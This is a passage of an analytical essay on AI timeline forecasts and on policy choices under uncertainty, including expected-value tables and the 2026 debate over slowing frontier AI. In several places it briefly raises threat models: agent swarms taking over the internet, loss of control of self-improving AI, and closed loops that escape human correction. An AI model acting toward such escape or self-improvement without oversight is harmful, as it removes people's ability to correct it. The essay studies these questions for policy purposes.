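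Erdil has moved further than either of them over a longer period. In the 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Cotra, his median for AI that could automate 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, or about 2063. About a year and a half later, he put AI that could do any remote job 30 years away. By November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040, according to Patel. The three milestones differ a little, but full automation is probably the hardest, so the difference in wording does not explain the earlier date. Kokotajlo's estimate in 2023 was four years, or 2027. He then shifted towards later dates, but his present view is close to 2027 again.

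Other readers of the METR report changed their minds less. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the public version left out too much. Cotra, who is alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Naam credits the forecasters with some very accurate predictions, made before companies had published figures on real work, but says those figures should now lead them to expect slower progress.

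### Whether they should have moved sooner

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks forecasters who made large revisions after the METR report were probably wise to do so, but that such revisions are also a sign of an earlier mistake. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others are now overreacting.

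A large revision is reasonable if the evidence was surprising. METR had seen scores for unreleased models, and readers had good reason to discount a company's claims about itself until an outsider checked them. Lifland and his colleagues had made their previous forecast in August, before Anthropic published its estimate. But anyone who read that estimate in September could have foreseen that METR might confirm it, and should have revised their forecast part of the way then.

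People who react too little to each piece of news tend to revise repeatedly in the same direction. In April, August and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone the same way a quarter of the time, so the pattern is only weak evidence of under-reaction.

A revision is most useful to others when the forecaster says which expectation failed. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long. Readers can then adjust any other forecast that relied on the fourfold figure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion,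 so the same error could affect their next forecast.

### Whether moving dates discredit the method

A forecast can still be reasonable if its date keeps changing, although some critics consider such forecasts worthless. Elon Musk is the familiar bad example. Almost every year from 2015 to 2025, he predicted that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away. His confidence counts against him more than the changing date does. If ten such predictions each had a 50% chance of coming true, independently of the others, all ten would fail about once in a thousand times. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year also moves her date by a year every year, but if her estimate is right, ten years in a row would pass without AGI about 35% of the time.

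The AI Futures Project replies that it revises its forecasts in both directions, which someone merely postponing a failed prophecy would not do. That answers the comparison with Musk, but forecasters who revise in both directions can still overreact to news. For a probability that starts at p, the squared changes until the question resolves should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p). If p is 50%, that is 0.25. Three moves between 50% and 80% already add up to 0.27, before the final move to 0% or 100%. Exceeding the average on one question is weak evidence of overreaction, but a forecaster who exceeded it on many questions would be overreacting. Kokotajlo's table can't be tested this way because it mixes three milestones. Publishing a probability for one fixed event and deadline in every update would make the test possible.

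A better criticism is that the dates depend heavily on assumptions the data do not settle. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this about time horizons, where people disagree strongly about whether each doubling will be easier than the last. Its forecasters also use their own judgement to adjust the model's output. In August, Lifland was glad he had once chosen 2030 for a superhuman coder instead of an earlier model's December 2028, because the later date now looked more accurate. In November he moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. His reasons may have been good both times, but a single new estimate can evidently move these dates by years, so people who use them should plan for a wide range.

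### What would separate the views

The next table lists observations for which at least one side has said what it expects. The figures for May and July 2027 are extrapolated from published estimates and are not anyone's own forecast.

| Observation | Faster view | Slower view |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up progress at Anthropic | Keeps rising, to about 3.5 times by May 2027 if growth since May 2026 continues | Levels off, perhaps because computing power for experiments runs short |
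| Full automation of AI research | Kokotajlo: slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Erdil: 10% to 20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years |
| Length of real research tasks that agents complete | Grows about as fast as on METR's tests | Naam: falls further behind the tests |
| Learning an unfamiliar task | Kokotajlo: AI soon learns quickly from little data | Narayanan: open-ended work still requires long experience in real organisations |
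| Anthropic's annualised revenue | About $325 billion to $455 billion by July 2027 at the AI Futures Project's estimated growth rate | No figure stated, but growth slows early |
| Employment and economic growth | Little change until AI research is automated | Gradual change throughout |

The speed-up at Anthropic could be informative soonest. If the extra speed from AI rose from 20% in May 2026 to 70% in November, it multiplied by 3.5 in six months. Another six months at that rate would bring it to 245%, or about 3.5 times the pace without AI. If the pace in May 2027 is still near 1.7 times, that would count against compounding, while 3 times or more would be hard to explain on the slower view. About 2.5 times would be consistent with both views. The test depends on Anthropic sharing the data with outsiders again and on a rough estimate for May 2026.

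Long projects are a good test because the two sides already disagree about recent data. The Redwood Research forecaster estimates that horizons on tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tests but, unlike Naam, does not see the gap growing rapidly. If the two-hour horizon implied by OpenAI's October 2026 records doubled every four months, it would reach about 16 hours by October 2027. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach between six and seven hours. If OpenAI keeps publishing these records and adds tasks that take a person several days, outsiders could see which rate is more accurate.

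Patel says Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but in their conversation Kokotajlo was more guarded about when full automation will come and how fast things will move afterward. Erdil's predictions for 2027, about video games and laundry-folding robots, would fit both his own view and Kokotajlo's if they came true. Recording how much practice an AI system needs to master a game it has never seen would be more informative.

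*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes this measure and two others: the number of open mathematical problems AI can solve, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, argues that most of the work of building AGI is choosing measures that AI systems can't satisfy by cheating. An unfamiliar game partly avoids her objection if the testers keep it secret until the test, because nobody can train a model on it in advance.

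AI's performance on ordinary errands will probably take a while to show which view is more accurate. Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and cannot edit his videos, but he expects narrow skill at AI research to lead to general ability within about a year, so if AI still fails at errands in 2027, that wouldn't count much against his view. If AI can reliably shop or plan a wedding, that would count against Narayanan's view, as he has said in advance.

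Revenue is a more useful near-term indicator than employment or economic growth, because the AI Futures Project uses it as an input to its forecasts and has published what it expects. In August, its median estimate was that the leading company's annualised revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, though it expected growth to slow. Applying that rate to Anthropic's reported $65 billion in July 2026 gives the range in the table. Revenue far below that range would weaken one of the group's three methods for estimating when the automated coder will arrive, even if the wider economy looked just as both sides expect.

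## How to decide while forecasts disagree

By late 2027, it may be possible to tell whose forecasts were better from the speed-up at Anthropic, the length of the research tasks that agents complete and the growth of AI revenue. Governments and companies can't postpone every decision until then. They could base their decisions on forecasters' probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not do so for the most extreme risks.

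### Whether guesses should guide public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that forecasts of existential risk may help companies and interest academics, but object to using them to make laws. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that an expert's intuition is not enough, even when expressed as a number. In September 2026, they still listed the essay among their foundational work in *at a glance*.

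Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. One is to use past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from earlier accidents. Choosing a different set of accidents might change that estimate by 20%. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI, and they think the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions, are weak evidence about whether companies will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

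A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have data on thousands of small ones. They can work out how often large impacts should happen, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin world agriculture.

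The remaining justification is a forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to AI catastrophes. They also argue that scoring rules barely detect people who overestimate rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence using the Brier score would take about a trillion forecasts.

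That number applies to a demanding case, where the two forecasters answer different questions and only 1% of the questions concern events that rare. About a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and all of them concerned rare events. A tendency to overestimate rare events is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody can collect a thousand comparable questions about AI catastrophes.

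Published estimates of the chance of doom vary enough to cause concern. Axios reports that Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, while LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

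The usual reply is that every policy implies a judgement about probability. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger were too unlikely, or too hard to prevent, to be worth the money. If the government refuses to state a probability, it is still making that judgement, but the judgement is harder to criticise.

Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander agreed, but thought policies should also do well if the risk is high.

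Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. Their criticism is strongest against laws that depend on a particular probability estimate. It is weaker against asking how probable the harm would have to be to justify a law, because officials can answer that without trusting anyone's estimate.

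### How to state an uncertain forecast

A forecast is more useful to officials if it gives probabilities for several deadlines, not just a median date. In *AI #194*, thezvi advises readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal.

Forecasters should also state what they assume people will do. Amodei (2026) objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in the view that careful companies can make AI safe, but his point about forecasts holds anyway. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated this point with asteroids. If people would almost certainly deflect a dangerous asteroid, the chance of a catastrophe is close to zero, but that would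 be a terrible reason to stop preparing.

Estimating the probability of each step separately shows where a measure would help. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 if no government intervenes, a 40% chance that an intelligence explosion follows, and a 15% chance that people then permanently lose control. Multiplying these gives a 1.8% chance that all three happen. Safety research that halved the last figure would lower the total to 0.9%. A slowdown that cut the first figure from 30% to 10% would lower the total to 0.6%, but it might only delay some of that risk until 2029 or later.

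When the inputs are very uncertain, an average can mislead. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but he prefers to show the whole spread of possible values. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The average is about 10%, which is the right number for a decision that cannot wait. But if a year of research could reveal which value is correct, the average alone would not show how valuable that research is.

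In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but proposes tools besides probabilities for describing uncertainty. Forecasters should explain how they arrived at their estimates, whatever format they use. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the 2022 forecasting tournament for publishing participants' reasons, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only aggregate results.

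### When a measure is worth its cost

The standard rule for acting under uncertainty is to take a measure when

probability of the danger × loss avoided > cost of the measure

Dividing both sides by the loss avoided gives the lowest probability at which the measure is worth taking:

break-even probability = cost / loss avoided

Suppose a danger would cause $100 billion of damage. An audit programme that costs $2 billion and would prevent $40 billion of the damage breaks even if the danger is 5% likely. A slowdown that costs $30 billion and would prevent all the damage breaks even if the danger is 30% likely.

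Suppose the danger would arrive if and only if an intelligence explosion happened before 2029. Erdil gives this a 20% chance and Kokotajlo "above 50%", counted here as 50%. The audits would have an expected net benefit of $6 billion on Erdil's figure and $18 billion on Kokotajlo's, so both should support them. The slowdown would have an expected net loss of $10 billion on Erdil's figure and an expected net gain of $20 billion on Kokotajlo's, so they should disagree about it. A government considering only the audits would make the same choice at either probability, so it does not need to know which forecaster is right.

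Someone who puts the chance of the danger at 1% should still reject the audits. So the rule doesn't make everyone agree, but it shows which disagreements matter for a particular choice.

Comparing each measure only with doing nothing can make the expensive one look better than it is. Choosing the slowdown instead of audits costs $28 billion more and prevents another $60 billion of damage if the danger occurs. The slowdown is therefore better than the audits only if the probability of the danger is above about 47%. At 50%, its expected advantage is just $2 billion, so a small change in the inputs would reverse the choice.

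### What waiting is worth

Waiting has value if it brings information that could change the decision. The table extends the example to plans in which a government slows AI down only after a clear warning. Losses are in billions of dollars and include the cost of the measures.

| Plan | Loss if the danger never comes | Loss if it comes | Expected loss at 20% | Expected loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
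| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Audits now | 2 | 62 | 14 | 32 |
| Slow down now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait, and slow down after a warning | 0 | 30 if the warning is in time | 6 | 15 |
| Audits now, and slow down after a warning | 2 | 32 if the warning is in time | 8 | 17 |

If the warning always arrives in time, both forecasters do best by waiting, since the government then pays for a slowdown only when it needs one. If the warning comes too late, the full $100 billion loss occurs. For the forecaster at 50%, waiting is better than slowing down now only if the chance of a late warning is below about 43%. Auditing in the meantime raises that limit to about 87%, because audits prevent some of the damage even without a warning. For the forecaster at 20%, an immediate slowdown is never the best plan in this example.

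If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for preparing governments for advanced AI, acknowledges that uncertainty makes delay tempting but similarly warns that delay has its own risks.

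Even if small failures come first, waiting is safe only when people can repair the damage and have a response ready. AI improving faster than institutions can react would make waiting dangerous, as would progress that both creates a danger and makes it harder to detect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a law takes two years to pass, legislators who share that worry would have to start before the evidence is clear, but they could make the law's strictest provisions depend on later evidence.

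### Expected value, precaution and acceptable results

Choosing the plan with the lowest expected loss uses all the available information, but it can let tiny probabilities of enormous losses dominate the decision. If someone values humanity's future at a billion billion dollars, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it is an expected loss of a trillion dollars. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Even without such extreme valuations, a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic policies, so they object to using a 1% estimate that wasn't produced by any method.

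Part of the problem is that the calculation is incomplete. Drastic policies can also carry a small chance of disaster, for example by giving a government powers that it later abuses. Anyone who counts the remote catastrophes a policy might prevent has to count those it might cause, and the result may then depend on two guesses instead of one.

Under a strict form of precaution, a government chooses the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, that means slowing down now, which never costs more than $30 billion. The rule ignores probability, so a government following it would slow down even if the chance of danger were one in a million. It also gives no clear answer when every option could end badly. Amodei fears that if democracies stopped, authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and that people would die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure.

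Another approach is to choose measures that do acceptably in every plausible scenario. Suppose officials will accept losing at most $10 billion if the danger never comes and $65 billion if it does. Only the two plans with immediate audits are sure to meet both limits. If the second limit falls to $50 billion, no plan is sure to meet both, and the plan for audits with a later slowdown meets both only if the warning comes in time. The result therefore depends on the limits officials choose and on which scenarios they consider plausible. If they add a scenario in which audits achieve nothing, for example, every cheap plan fails.

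People can agree more easily on a list of scenarios and tolerable losses than on a probability, so this approach suits the present disagreement about AI. It works best for cheap measures. It can't settle whether to take an expensive measure that is essential in one scenario and wasteful in all the others. Someone then has to judge how likely the scenario that requires the measure is.

### Measures that both sides support

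In their joint article for Asterisk, the two sides of the *AI 2027* debate supported transparency, auditing and incident reporting. They agreed that governments need to be able to follow what happens inside the AI industry and should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

Like the audits in the example, these measures are useful whether AI develops gradually or quickly. If it develops gradually, inspectors and better reporting still help governments deal with fraud, faulty medical tools and hacking. If it develops quickly, they give governments earlier warning. Building capacity is especially urgent because it takes time. *Radical Optionality* argues for starting now if there is a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, even though nobody knows what form it would take.

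An audit may be uninformative even if it has support in principle. Anthropic's redactions, for example, kept readers from checking much of METR's reasoning. An audit law would have to specify what evaluators may publish and who can overrule a company's redactions.

This agreement does not extend to government prohibitions. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to Derek Thompson, who accepts much of their account of the economy but thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary measures, such as limits on what companies may release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* instead proposes resilience, which means many smaller measures that help society withstand attacks and accidents.

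Stephen Downes, a blogger who disagrees with the essay, summarises its three objections to extraordinary intervention. Such intervention restricts people because of harms that have not happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The first objection is strong for dangers that society can survive and learn from, but much weaker for a permanent loss of control, since nobody could pass a law after it happened. The other two concern how a government acts, and an ordinary law that applied only to the companies creating the risk would largely answer them.

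### Commitments that depend on a measurement

A company or government can agree in advance to take a burdensome step if a measurement passes a threshold. People who disagree about how likely that is can still support the commitment. Those who think the threshold will never be reached expect to give up almost nothing, and those who expect it to be reached soon get the protection they want.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to show they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, along with other tests, and would base the first threshold on how well people can monitor the model. It also wants to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities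 improve.

Choosing what to measure is a serious difficulty. Perplexity barely reflected the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so a threshold based on it alone could miss most of an improvement in models' abilities. The other tests OpenAI mentions would have to make up for this, but OpenAI has not said how much weight it would give them.

The value that triggers a commitment can be just as contentious. Anthropic, for example, promised stronger precautions if AI doubled the company's pace of progress, and METR's rough estimate leaves open whether that has happened. The promise already applies if it holds unless evaluators can rule out a doubling, but not if they must be sure of one. Anthropic's critics and defenders can argue about this indefinitely unless the commitment states who measures, how sure they must be, and what happens while the answer is unclear.

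In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) opposes making slowdowns depend mainly on proof of safety, because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputed judgements about which models are safe. He would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He still wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts companies even less than governments to weigh the risks of the companies' own work.

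Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, is probably a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. He thinks the need for human involvement is good because it gives people opportunities to notice and correct problems. Amodei also wants to prevent a closed loop, and Ball would apply legal limits only to something similar.

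A ban on closed loops fits the decision rule well. If AI can't run the whole research process alone, the ban forbids nothing companies could otherwise do, so it imposes little burden apart from inspections. It significantly restricts companies only if AI can run the process alone, which is also when the danger is greatest. The main difficulty is defining a closed loop, because a company could have one person approve every step without understanding any of them.

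### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for "pacing", meaning slowing the improvement of AI enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping it. He proposed giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, having companies in democratic countries coordinate, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. In his view, a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

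The extra time would help only if companies used it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists Amodei's four priorities: running AI systems more securely, training them to behave as intended, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them better.

On 30 November he followed this with principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, accept independent testing and host embedded evaluators. Regulators could block models that pass capability thresholds without the corresponding safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait.

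Anthropic has started with smaller steps. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period. La Nación reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each step would delay two milestones. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies apply them consistently from early 2027 or throughout the acceleration.

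| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | Not given separately |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Postponing one training run has little effect because research continues in the meantime. A waiting period does more because researchers always have to work with an older model. These medians are rough, since they come from wide ranges and from a group whose model had not anticipated METR's findings. Even so, two to five months is far less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. To gain that much time, the agency would need a much longer waiting period or additional measures.

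Lifland considers the proposals a step in the right direction but wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks many years of work are needed before anyone can build superintelligence safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's racing encourages other companies to race, and thinks even its best safety practices are woefully inadequate.

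Other companies have taken different approaches since October. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and complained that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. In response, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Meanwhile, Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

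Some opponents distrust the people who would enforce a slowdown. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker, argues that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials in charge. He also fears that established companies would write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. Both are real dangers, and a company about to lose its lead would have a motive to support such rules. But Amodei does propose a defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would also not affect most start-ups until they reached the frontier.

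Other opponents doubt that an intelligence explosion is close enough to justify a long pause. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each further improvement in AI costs more research money, which makes an explosion less likely. If they are right, a long pause would delay useful products to prevent an explosion that was not about to happen. A waiting period would do less harm in that case, because a company that doesn't depend on its newest model for research loses little by waiting to use it.

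The objection with the most influence on governments is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that this lead matters less than computing power, and that the United States has about nine times as much of it for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, the extra computing power lets the United States run more AI researchers and more experiments. The advantage would shrink if export controls failed, or if China combined its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

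China also depends on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for six months, their Chinese competitors would have less to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

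These estimates suggest that the United States could slow down alone for a few months without losing its lead. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, which the estimates do not support, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. The prospects for one are uncertain. In September, China called the proposals for pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, but the two governments agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, Lifland would have American companies resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind.
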